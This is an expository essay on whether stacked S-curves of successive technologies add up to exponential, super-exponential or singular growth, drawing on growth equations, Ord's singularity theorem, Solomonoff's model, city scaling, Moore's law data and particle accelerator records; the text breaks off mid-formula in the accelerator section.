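# Stacked S-curves as evidence for one accelerating trend in human capability

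## The argument and the growth curves it relies on

Accelerating change is the idea that technical progress speeds up, so that each century, and lately each decade, brings more than the one before. Single technologies don't behave like this. The top speed of propeller aircraft rose slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, so its graph looks like a stretched letter S. The stacked S-curve argument is an attempt to reconcile the two. It holds that when an old technology levels off, a new one takes over, and the larger curve spanning the whole succession, the *envelope*, keeps climbing. In stronger versions of the argument, the envelope climbs ever more steeply and ends in a sudden break called the singularity.

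François Meyer and Jacques Vallée made an early version of this argument in 1975. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, they argued that power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting had all grown faster than exponentially, and that each long curve consisted of smaller S-curves for individual technologies. They expected either some "soft regulation" or a catastrophe to end this growth before it reached infinity.

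Most people know the argument from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he uses *paradigm* to mean one method of doing a job, such as computing with vacuum tubes, and argues that the shift to a new paradigm "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential". According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, this distinction between one technology's path and the overall pattern is what separates Kurzweil from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity".

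Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Each paradigm improves along an S-curve and then flattens.
2. New paradigms keep replacing the flattening ones.
3. The envelope of all these S-curves grows at least exponentially.
4. The envelope's doubling time, the time it takes to double, is shrinking.
5. The envelopes in many different fields reflect one trend in human capability.
6. Extending that trend forward leads to a sudden break.

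Few people dispute that single technologies follow S-curves. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, found that forecasters used S-curves more than any other growth curve, but popularity among forecasters is weak evidence. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) cites better evidence from Arnulf Grübler's studies of canals, railways, motorways and airlines, all of which spread along S-curves. However, the spread of a technology is not quite the same as its improvement.

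The premise that a better technology will replace each one that reaches its limit is weaker. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post mostly about AI forecasts, uses the airspeed record as an example. Three or four generations of engine each improved, hit a limit and were replaced by a better one, until the last reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody then had the economic or regulatory will to build its successor, and the record still stands. A series of S-curves can therefore end for reasons other than physical limits.

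Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, accepts S-curves but uses them to dispute the rest of the argument. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually proves to be an S-curve. If so, the envelope of the stacked S-curves is also an S-curve and would eventually level off.

### Five kinds of growth

Let A be the growing quantity and dA/dt its rate of growth, the amount it gains per unit of time.

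In *linear* growth A gains the same amount every year. In *exponential* growth the gain is proportional to what is already there:

dA/dt = kA

Here k is a constant, the percentage growth rate written as a fraction, so the doubling time is also constant. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and doubles again in the next 70, as the computer scientist Ed Felten explains in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

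*Logistic* growth, the standard S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest, in absolute terms, when A reaches half of K. After that the gains shrink, and the bracket approaches zero as A nears K. The physicist John Platt (1965) described this pattern when he compared indices of technical achievement to a colony of bacteria, which doubles every generation until it starts to run out of food. He concluded that no such curve could continue indefinitely in any field. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve that forecasters often use, grows fastest before it is halfway to its limit.

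To allow for growth that feeds on itself more or less strongly, economists raise A to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

The philosopher Toby Ord works through the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about AI systems that help to build their successors. When r = 1, growth is again exponential. When r lies between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the yearly gain, and growth is slower than any exponential (at r = ½, A grows with the square of time). At r = 0 growth is linear, and below 0 it is slower still. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly gain, so growth is *hyperbolic* and A goes to infinity at a finite date.

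That last result follows from a line of calculus. With r = 2, the solution is A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting value. The denominator falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where the formula has no finite value. Mathematicians call this date a singularity.

A narrow range of curves grows faster than any exponential but more slowly than a hyperbola. If the yearly gain is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, dA/dt = kA log A, growth is *doubly exponential*, meaning that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date. The power-law equation can't produce this growth for any value of r, so people who use only that equation tend to assume that anything faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date.

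All five curves in the table below start at 10 and initially grow by 1 a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola has r = 2.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 25.2 | 27.2 | 35.0 | infinite |
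| 20 | 30.0 | 50.6 | 73.9 | 242 | none |
| 50 | 60.0 | 96.6 | 1,484 | 590 million | none |

At year 5 the logistic and the exponential differ by 2%, and real data are rarely good enough to tell them apart. By year 50 the exponential is fifteen times higher.

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The doubly exponential curve takes 6.1 years for its first doubling, then 4.8, then 4.0. The hyperbola takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit in before year 10. A curve can therefore have a shrinking doubling time and never reach infinity, depending on how fast the doubling time shrinks.

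### Reading a logarithmic plot

On an ordinary graph, the faster growth curves all look flat for a while and then very steep. A logarithmic plot makes them easier to tell apart. Each equal step up its vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Exponential growth, which multiplies by the same factor every year, appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A logistic curve starts almost straight and then bends towards the horizontal. *Super-exponential* growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises, appears as a curve that bends upward. Kurzweil plotted computing machines this way and found an upward bend.

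The upward bend is weaker evidence of super-exponential growth than it looks. Strictly, growth is super-exponential only if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which means that its percentage rate must climb past every fixed level. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes how a shift from one steady exponential rate to a higher one can produce the same bend. On a logarithmic plot, the two periods are straight lines of different slope, and the stretch that joins them curves upward. If the data cover only that stretch, the growth looks super-exponential.

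One remedy is to compare how well different curves predict data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability, using several shapes, including a straight line and a hyperbola. This method is better than judging a bend by eye, but it can't establish what happens far outside the data.

### Three different conclusions

People who accept some version of the argument often slide between three conclusions that need quite different evidence.

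The mildest conclusion is that capability will keep growing exponentially because new paradigms will keep arriving. This needs only the first three premises and would matter a great deal in practice, but it doesn't involve a break. An exponential looks the same from every point on it, and where it seems to turn vertical depends on the graph's vertical scale. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but adds that growth rates stay finite and that the rupture exists from the perspective of present-day humans. Read that way, the break comes from comparing a growing quantity with a fixed human ability to keep up, rather than from the curve alone.

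A stronger conclusion is that growth is super-exponential but finite at every date. The evidence for it would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking over a long period, not just a single shift from one rate to another. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. It grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is extremely fast but never infinite, though a reader of the economic literature might mistake it for a hyperbola.

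The strongest conclusion is that capability grows to infinity at a particular date. Finite data cannot establish this without an assumption about the underlying equation, because the date depends on how the curve behaves all the way up. Ord also proves that when progress comes in separate rounds, the length of the rounds must shrink towards zero for this to happen, which is a much more demanding condition than a shrinking doubling time.

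Some proponents move rather quickly from exponential to hyperbolic growth. Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, starts from exponential trends in innovation, observes that information transmission has sped up faster than exponentially over two centuries, and calls the process super-exponential and "possibly hyperbolic". He then lists estimates of the year of the singularity. Those estimates depend on the claim he qualifies with "possibly", since only hyperbolic growth yields a year.

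### What "singularity" means

The word makes the confusion worse. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature:

- accelerating change: exponential or super-exponential growth of technology
- self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop
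- superintelligence: the arrival of minds well beyond the human level
- prediction horizon: a point past which nobody can foresee events
- phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection that pays off more and more, and then brings on a crisis
- inflexion point: the midpoint of one enormous S-curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration
- infinite progress: a rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time

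Only infinite progress is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Defining the singularity as an inflexion point means nearly the opposite, because progress begins to slow at that point.

A *technological* singularity is a period of change so fast that it breaks with earlier history. It need not involve anything infinite, or even any acceleration. In the simplest model in Sandberg's survey, machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant, and the singularity occurs when the lines cross. Felten wrote in his post that virtually nothing grows super-exponentially. In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that almost every measure of human output had grown that way over long periods, and that if growth rates rose much further, say to 10% or 100% a year, most people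 would call that a singularity.

A *mathematical* singularity is a feature of a formula that marks where the formula must fail. Sandberg compares it to the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which physicists take as signs that the theories have reached their limits, while still accepting their predictions elsewhere. Critics therefore can't dismiss a growth model merely because it goes to infinity in 2050, but that date marks only the model's breakdown, and something else must already have taken over by then.

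Sandberg also notes that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. The data are evidence about a large process already under way. If a new mechanism caused a break from that process, centuries of earlier curves might contain no sign of it.

### Measuring capability by proxy

In 1952 the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew a single, ever-steeper curve of human achievement that covered science, technology and transport. Black Gate, a fantasy magazine, observes that the graph has no numbers on it. Numbers would have been hard to supply, because human capability has no agreed unit and nobody has ever measured it directly. Every test of the argument therefore uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity taken to stand for capability.

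Six proxies matter most: the energy of particle accelerators together with the size of science, which Gerald Holton and Derek de Solla Price studied; world population; gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year; the computing power a fixed sum of money buys; the spacing of turning points in evolution and history; and AI systems' test scores.

A proxy can mislead by tracking the wrong thing. Population, for example, depends on biology as well as technology, and Sandberg warns that it need not follow the technological factors of interest. The choice of scale can also mislead, though less obviously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given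 opponent, and those odds have risen exponentially over the same games.

Taking logarithms in this way turns an exponential into a straight line and a doubly exponential curve into an ordinary exponential, so whether a proxy grows super-exponentially can depend on the choice of scale. Anyone who reports such growth should justify the scale. This is easy for counts of people, since two people are twice as many as one, but test scores often have no obvious scale. Taking logarithms can't remove a true mathematical singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date.

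## What a stack of S-curves adds up to

A stack of S-curves can add up to an exponential, to something far faster, or to one more S-curve, so paradigm shifts don't necessarily produce the continuing exponential that Kurzweil claims. The outcome depends on how much each paradigm raises the ceiling and how long it lasts before the next one takes over. The S-shape of the individual curves affects only the temporary deviations from the overall trend.

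Suppose capability starts at 1 and each paradigm multiplies it by ten, so after n paradigms it is 10^n. If every paradigm lasts 20 years, the envelope is exponential, with a doubling time of about 6 years.

If the paradigms get shorter, so that the nth lasts 20/n years (20, then 10, then 6.7, then 5), ten of them take about 59 years and a hundred take about 104. The number of finished paradigms then grows roughly exponentially with time, and capability, which is ten raised to that number, grows doubly exponentially. Capability remains finite at any given time because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only finitely many paradigms fit into any finite period.

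If each paradigm instead lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 years, and capability goes to infinity in year 40. The envelope obeys dA/dt = kA^r at the changeover points, with r about 1.3, so the growth is hyperbolic. This timetable soon becomes absurd, since the tenth paradigm lasts two weeks, the twentieth 20 minutes and the thirtieth about a second.

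Setting a minimum duration of one year removes the infinity. The durations still halve at first, running 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, but then stay at 1 year. From about year 39, capability grows as an ordinary exponential, rising tenfold every year and doubling in less than four months.

The multipliers matter just as much. If every paradigm lasts 20 years but each multiplier is the square root of the last (10, then 3.2, then 1.8), the exponents of ten add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2. Capability therefore never passes 100 times its starting level. The envelope is a Gompertz curve, which flattens even though new paradigms keep arriving every 20 years.

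| Length of each paradigm | Multiplier | 10th paradigm ends | 100th paradigm ends | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | ten | year 200 | year 2,000 | exponential |
| 20/n years | ten | year 59 | year 104 | doubly exponential |
| half the last | ten | just before year 40 | just before year 40 | infinite at year 40 |
| half the last, at least one year | ten | year 44 | year 134 | fast exponential from year 39 |
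| 20 years | square root of the last | year 200 | year 2,000 | levels off at 100 |

An observer in year 30 of this example would have seen one 20-year paradigm and one 10-year paradigm, and could not tell the doubly exponential timetable from the one that ends in infinity. Adding a one-year minimum to the halving timetable makes no difference until nearly year 39.

### Ceilings that rise by themselves

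The example takes its durations and multipliers as given. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, built a model that generates them. They started from the logistic equation and let the ceiling K depend on how large the population had been some time earlier:

dN/dt = N − N²/K(t), where K(t) = a + bN(t − τ)

Here N is the size of a population or economy, a is the ceiling that nature provides, b is how much each unit of past activity adds to the ceiling, and τ is the delay before that addition takes effect. When the delay is long, N rises along an S-curve to the current ceiling, levels off, and rises again once its earlier growth has raised the ceiling.

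If b is above 1, each plateau is roughly b times as high as the last and growth is exponential on average. With b = 10 and a delay of 20 years, the result is close to the tenfold, 20-year stack. If b lies between 0 and 1, the steps get smaller and N settles at a/(1 − b). If b is below −1, so that activity destroys resources, and the delay is long enough, N swings more and more widely until it hits zero. *Population dynamics with nonlinear delayed carrying capacity* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2014) lets the ceiling depend on past size in more complicated ways and again finds stepwise growth without limit, stepwise growth to a plateau, and growth to infinity at a finite date.

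Garrett (2012), an atmospheric scientist, examined how fast new resources must appear for growth to speed up. *Modes of growth in dynamic systems* treats growth as a flow of material from a reservoir into a system. In this model, the system's percentage growth rate rises only if the reservoir grows more than two-thirds as fast as the system does. If the reservoir expands at a steady rate, the system's growth rate climbs to 1.5 times that rate and stays there, so the "explosive" phase is a transition from one exponential to a faster one. For raindrops, the model predicts that explosive growth starts at a radius of about 20 micrometres, close to what meteorologists observe. But the two-thirds threshold comes from the geometry of flows across a surface, so there is little reason to expect the same number in technology.

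### When continuous feedback reaches infinity

Capability can also speed up its own growth. Ord works out when this leads to infinity for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the rate of growth at each level of capability. Climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A). The whole climb, from the starting level A₀ upwards without end, therefore takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

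If f is always positive and this total is finite, capability reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A², the total is 1/A₀, the same date as in the hyperbola formula. For f(A) = A, the total is infinite, because every doubling takes as long as the last.

The doubly exponential case, f(A) = A log A, only just fails the condition. The time needed to reach level A grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. Multiplying f by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which is also finite at every date, and one can keep adding logarithms in this way forever. But raising the last factor in any of these formulas to a power even slightly above 1 brings back the singularity.

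The roboticist Hans Moravec had found much of this earlier. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that humans add to the world's knowledge W at a steady rate and that computers add to it in proportion to their total power V, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. If V equals W, knowledge grows exponentially. If V equals W², perhaps because knowledge increases both the number of computers and the power of each, W goes to infinity in a finite time. Moravec had expected W to remain finite at all times under any assumption between these two.

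In the follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents just above 1. He found that the singularity comes later as the exponent falls, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. With an exponent of 1.01 and a starting value of 1, it occurs at time 100.

Nobody can measure the returns to research accurately enough to distinguish an exponent of 1.01 from one of 1, or from A log A. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of researchers and each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to log A. Kurzweil favoured A log A on similar grounds. But Ord grants that this would happen only under narrow conditions, and that it would fail if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

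### Generation time

These equations all assume that an improvement immediately speeds up further work. In practice, people have to design, build and start using an improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the *generation time*, and much of his paper is about how much it changes.

If a rule adds A² to A in each round and the rounds have a fixed length, A grows doubly exponentially. The continuous version of the rule produces hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth in fixed rounds cannot do this, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date.

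For rounds of varying length, let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

Both conditions are needed. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and finitely many improvements can't make A infinite. If the improvements never take A past some fixed level, A stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. Together the conditions are enough, because infinitely many rounds then finish within a finite time and carry A past every level.

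The theorem also applies to a stack of paradigms if each paradigm counts as one round. The 20/n timetable has no singularity because its durations add up to infinity. The stack with shrinking multipliers also has none, because its total improvement is limited. It would still stop at 100 even if each paradigm were half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many fitted into 40 years.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. Improvement is extremely fast, yet there is no singularity. In another, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches infinity after about 100.6 units of time, but by time 100 A has gained only about 516. So a process that ends in a mathematical singularity needn't look explosive for most of its course.

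Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. Even a minimum of one second is enough, because only finitely many generations can then occur before any given date. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades to design. Other kinds of improvement take months or seconds, but the quickest ones change only a small part of the process and soon run out of gains. If each generation then brings a fixed percentage improvement, growth settles into a fast exponential, as in the example with one-year paradigms, until capability nears a ceiling.

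Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every paradigm lasts 20 years, but the first multiplies capability by 10, the second by 100, the third by 10,000 and so on, with each multiplier the square of the last. The average doubling time halves with each paradigm, from 6 years to 3 to 1.5, and after a century capability has risen by a factor of 10^31. Capability is still finite, because each paradigm lasts 20 years however large its multiplier is.

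The one way around the theorem is a feedback with no delay. When Yukalov and colleagues modelled a population whose members cooperate rather than compete, the population could reach infinity at a finite date even with a long delay in the ceiling, because the cooperation took effect at once. This assumption is hard to defend for technology, since even a software improvement takes time to write and run.

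#### Computers that design computers

The best-known example of a shrinking generation time comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists joining the effort to make computing cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on machines. Then

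dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = kc

Solomonoff chose k so that the human community on its own would double x every four years, the pace he saw in 1985. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² makes the growth hyperbolic. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth of that only delays infinity to about 21 years.

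In Ord's simpler version, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The machines doing the research then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But however quickly new chips are designed, a factory still has to make them, and the tenth doubling would have to take about 34 hours, including manufacturing and installation.

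Solomonoff didn't expect an actual infinity, though he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He worried about the supply of new paradigms. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies had replaced vacuum tubes, then transistors, then early integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

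#### Harmless infinities

Some quantities can reach infinity without paradox. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose each paradigm cuts the failure rate to a tenth, which raises this average tenfold, and lasts half as long as the one before. In year 40 the average becomes infinite, which means only that the machine no longer fails. Perfect reliability may be unattainable in practice, and a perfectly reliable machine might still be poor at everything except its one task.

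### Cities that must keep innovating

So far the shortening of paradigms has been an assumption. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, derived it from data. The group, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, compared cities of different sizes within the same country and found that many quantities Y follow a simple rule:

Y = Y₀N^β

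where N is the city's population and β says how steeply Y rises with it. For new patents in 331 American cities β was 1.27, which means that a city twice as large produces about 20% more patents per person. It was 1.12 for American wages and 1.15 for the output of Chinese cities. For infrastructure it was below 1, with 0.77 for American petrol stations and 0.83 for German road surface, so larger cities need less of these per person.

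The growth equation treats a city as an organism that spends its resources on upkeep and expansion. Each resident costs R a year to maintain and each new one costs E to add, so Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt), or

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, the city grows along an S-curve and stops. If β is above 1 and the city starts with more resources than it needs for upkeep, the model has its population becoming infinite at a finite date. Resources run out before that date, and the model then predicts stagnation and collapse. To avoid this, the city needs an innovation large enough to restart the equation with new constants, after which it heads toward another crisis. The individual curves in this model therefore steepen until a resource shortage or an innovation interrupts them, whereas in the S-curve account each paradigm flattens by itself.

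The time available before each crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so larger cities must innovate more often. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate this time at roughly 50 years for a city of a million people. With β = 1.2, it shrinks slowly, to about 32 years at ten million people and 20 years at a hundred million.

As in Ord's theorem, the question is whether the intervals shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022), a paper on why nobody has detected alien civilisations, states that for β between 1 and 2 the intervals have no finite total, so a civilisation that met every deadline could in theory last for ever. This holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor, the intervals form a geometric series, which has a finite total for any β above 1. With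 a starting population of a million, β = 1.2 and a tenfold rise in each cycle, infinitely many cycles fit into about 135 years. Whether the total is finite therefore depends on both β and how much growth each innovation allows.

Wong and Bartlett doubt that any civilisation could keep up in either case, because the time between crises eventually falls below the time it takes to innovate. A single innovation that comes too late is enough to cause collapse, or at least a severe setback. A minimum generation time therefore has a much worse result here than in Ord's model, where growth only settles into a fast exponential.

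There is strong evidence for scaling but little for cycles. Most of the scaling data compare large and small cities at about the same date, which doesn't show how any one city changes as it grows. The main evidence for change over time is New York, where population growth accelerated in successively shorter bursts separated by brief slowdowns. The best fit has β = 1.09, which means a tenfold rise in population shortens the interval between cycles by only a fifth. This is one city with a handful of cycles, and the equation leaves out most of the reasons people move there.

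Bettencourt and colleagues thought that companies would probably need accelerating innovation too, but West later came to a different view. According to the Long Now Foundation (2017), a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, West holds that companies start out innovative, like cities, but their sales and profits don't keep pace with their size, and they eventually taper off and die. So increasing returns can't be assumed for every human organisation.

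### Cutting one curve into many

An exponential that doubles every six years can be described equally well as a stack of tenfold S-curves lasting 20 years each, hundredfold ones lasting 40 years, or twofold ones lasting six. With enough pieces, a stack of S-curves can form any smoothly rising curve, including the lower half of a single large S-curve that is about to flatten.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the usual example of a stack. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about computing for genetics, describes such trends as several S-curves superimposed. How many S-curves is less clear. Burg, Ausubel and Al-Ameri (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the most densely packed chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel, and fitted the same series in three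 ways:

- two successive exponentials, with doubling times of 17 and 33 months
- two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008
- six S-curves lasting 7 to 11 years each, most of them raising density about tenfold

Burg and colleagues compared the fits using a score that falls as accuracy improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The exponentials scored −26, the two S-curves −40 and the six S-curves −46. S-curves describe these data better than exponentials. Burg and colleagues could also match several of the six waves to real advances, such as the silicon-gate transistor.

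The count of six is less certain. Burg and colleagues searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches, which made them more likely to find that pattern. A flat stretch also may not mean that the technology has reached its limit, since a manufacturer that has paid for a new process wants to sell chips made with it for some years. For the period up to 1985, Burg and colleagues find three waves where Solomonoff counted two technologies, integrated circuits and large-scale integrated circuits. Anyone who measures whether paradigms are getting shorter has to decide first what counts as a paradigm, and dividing recent decades more finely would by itself produce an acceleration.

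The choice of fit also changes the forecast. If the later exponential is extended ten years beyond the data, chips become about twelve times as dense. Both S-curve fits instead level off near ten million transistors per square millimetre unless another wave begins, and neither fit indicates whether one will.

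## Particle accelerators and the size of science

Physicists were drawing envelopes before anyone had formulated Moore's law. In the 1950s M. Stanley Livingston, who had helped build the first cyclotron, plotted the energy of each new particle accelerator against the year it began operating. Accelerators smash fast particles such as protons into other matter, and higher energies can produce heavier new particles. In *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, beamjockey quotes Livingston's remark that the envelope was "remarkably close to a straight line" on a logarithmic plot. The envelope rose tenfold every six years, according to *Livingston plot*, an article in the magazine Symmetry.

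In *Scientific Research and Scholarship* (1962), the physicist and historian of science Gerald Holton built a general account of scientific growth around a chart of record accelerator energies. The chart starts in the early 1930s with a machine that gave protons about a million electronvolts (1 MeV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt. Cyclotrons soon reached higher energies, then levelled off because a cyclotron pushes particles at a fixed rhythm, and particles close to the speed of light fall out of step with it. Later machines varied the rhythm and reached higher energies still. Holton's line through the records rose tenfold about every five years, for example from 500 MeV in 1948 to 5,000 MeV (5 GeV) in 1953.

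### The escalation of discovery

Holton began by picturing researchers as ships searching an ocean for islands, where each island is an interesting idea, though he knew this model was inadequate.

1. A few ships, searching independently, find islands at a steady rate. The number left to find falls in a straight line.
2. News of their finds attracts more ships, so the number left falls faster.
3. The explorers share what they learn, which makes every search more effective. The number left now falls slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
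4. When few islands remain, recruits stop coming and explorers leave.

Turning the curve of islands left to find upside down gives an S-curve of discoveries made. Holton thought that a lively specialty in physics used up half its ideas in perhaps five to fifteen years. His example of an exhausted field is the magnetism of wires carrying a steady current. Oersted discovered the effect in 1820, other physicists quickly took up the subject, and by 1873 nobody was looking for further fundamental results.

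Holton added branching to explain why science does not end as gold-mining does. Work in a field that seems nearly exhausted can open up a larger one. Röntgen seemed to have exhausted the main features of X-rays in 1895, but in 1912 von Laue and two colleagues found that crystals diffract them, which transformed the study of both X-rays and crystals. Many of the most original researchers move to the new branch, recruits follow, and a new S-curve begins while work continues on the old one. Holton called this the *escalation* of discovery, and Kurzweil later made much the same claim about computing.

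Escalation explains how growth can continue, but not how fast. The model has no rule for how often a branch appears or how many ideas it opens up, the durations and multipliers that determine whether a stack of S-curves keeps rising. Holton did suggest rough values for experimental physics. He suggested that a team needs two to five years to exploit an idea, while rivals are already looking past it, and that inventive people want to improve on the last machine at least threefold, and preferably tenfold, because a 30% gain doesn't excite them. A tenfold rise every five years fits within those ranges.

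Holton argued that advances in science matter for the understanding they bring, so "our model for the growth of science must, and should, remain qualitative". He specifically warned against treating the energy of accelerated particles as a measure of understanding, and said he had chosen accelerators because data on them were easy to find. Other measures had grown far more slowly than accelerator energy, which doubled every 18 months on his line. The accuracy of clocks and of astronomical angle measurements doubled about every 20 years between 1600 and 1930.

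### When accelerators left the line

Holton's line rises tenfold every five years. Extended from 5 GeV in 1953, it goes through 14 tenfold steps in 70 years and reaches 5 × 10²³ electronvolts by 2023.

Comparing this with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the current record holder at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, takes a conversion. Holton's machines fired a beam at a stationary target, and most of the beam's energy went into carrying the debris forward. The LHC collides two beams head-on, which makes nearly all of their energy available. To match a head-on collision of energy E_cm, a beam hitting a stationary proton needs an energy of

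E_fixed ≈ E_cm² / (2mc²)

where mc², the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, is 0.938 GeV. The LHC's collisions reach 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV, so the equivalent is 13,600² / 1.876 ≈ 9.9 × 10⁷ GeV, or about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. That is five million times below the line, which passed 10¹⁷ in about 1989. Livingston's gentler six-year rate, started from the same point, still overshoots the LHC more than 20,000-fold.

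The table applies the same conversion to earlier record machines, using energies and dates compiled in *Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020). For the three older colliders, it pairs the highest energy each reached with the year it started, which slightly overstates their energies at startup.

| Machine | Year | Collision energy (GeV) | Fixed-target equivalent (eV) | Holton's line (eV) | Shortfall |
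|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven synchrotron | 1960 | 8 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 4 times |
| CERN's first proton collider | 1971 | 63 | 2.1 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 9 times |
| CERN proton–antiproton collider | 1981 | 910 | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5 times |
| Tevatron, near Chicago | 1987 | 1,960 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 15 times |
| LHC | 2023 | 13,600 | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5 million times |

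So accelerators were already below the line when Holton published it. They then ran roughly parallel to it for almost three decades, and between 1960 and 1987 the record rose tenfold about every five and a half years. From the Tevatron to the LHC, a tenfold rise took about 21 years. Shiltsev and Zimmermann date the slowdown to the early 1990s. They describe the earlier pace as tenfold per decade, but they measure collision energy. The fixed-target equivalent scales with the square of collision energy, so tenfold per decade on their measure is tenfold every five years on this one.

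The parallel stretch depended on a change of paradigm. The beams in CERN's 1971 collider carried 31 GeV each, slightly less than Brookhaven's 33 GeV beam eleven years earlier. Because they met head-on, they produced the same collision energy as a 2,100 GeV beam striking a stationary target. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found that no new machine had jumped more than ten years ahead of the previous trend, so new technologies took over fairly smoothly. But that analysis tested only for sudden leaps and wouldn't have detected a slowdown.

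### Physics, money and politics

Part of the explanation is physical. In a ring, magnets bend the beam, and Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2025), in *Accelerator Physics of Colliders*, give the energy each proton can have as

E ≈ 0.3 × B × R

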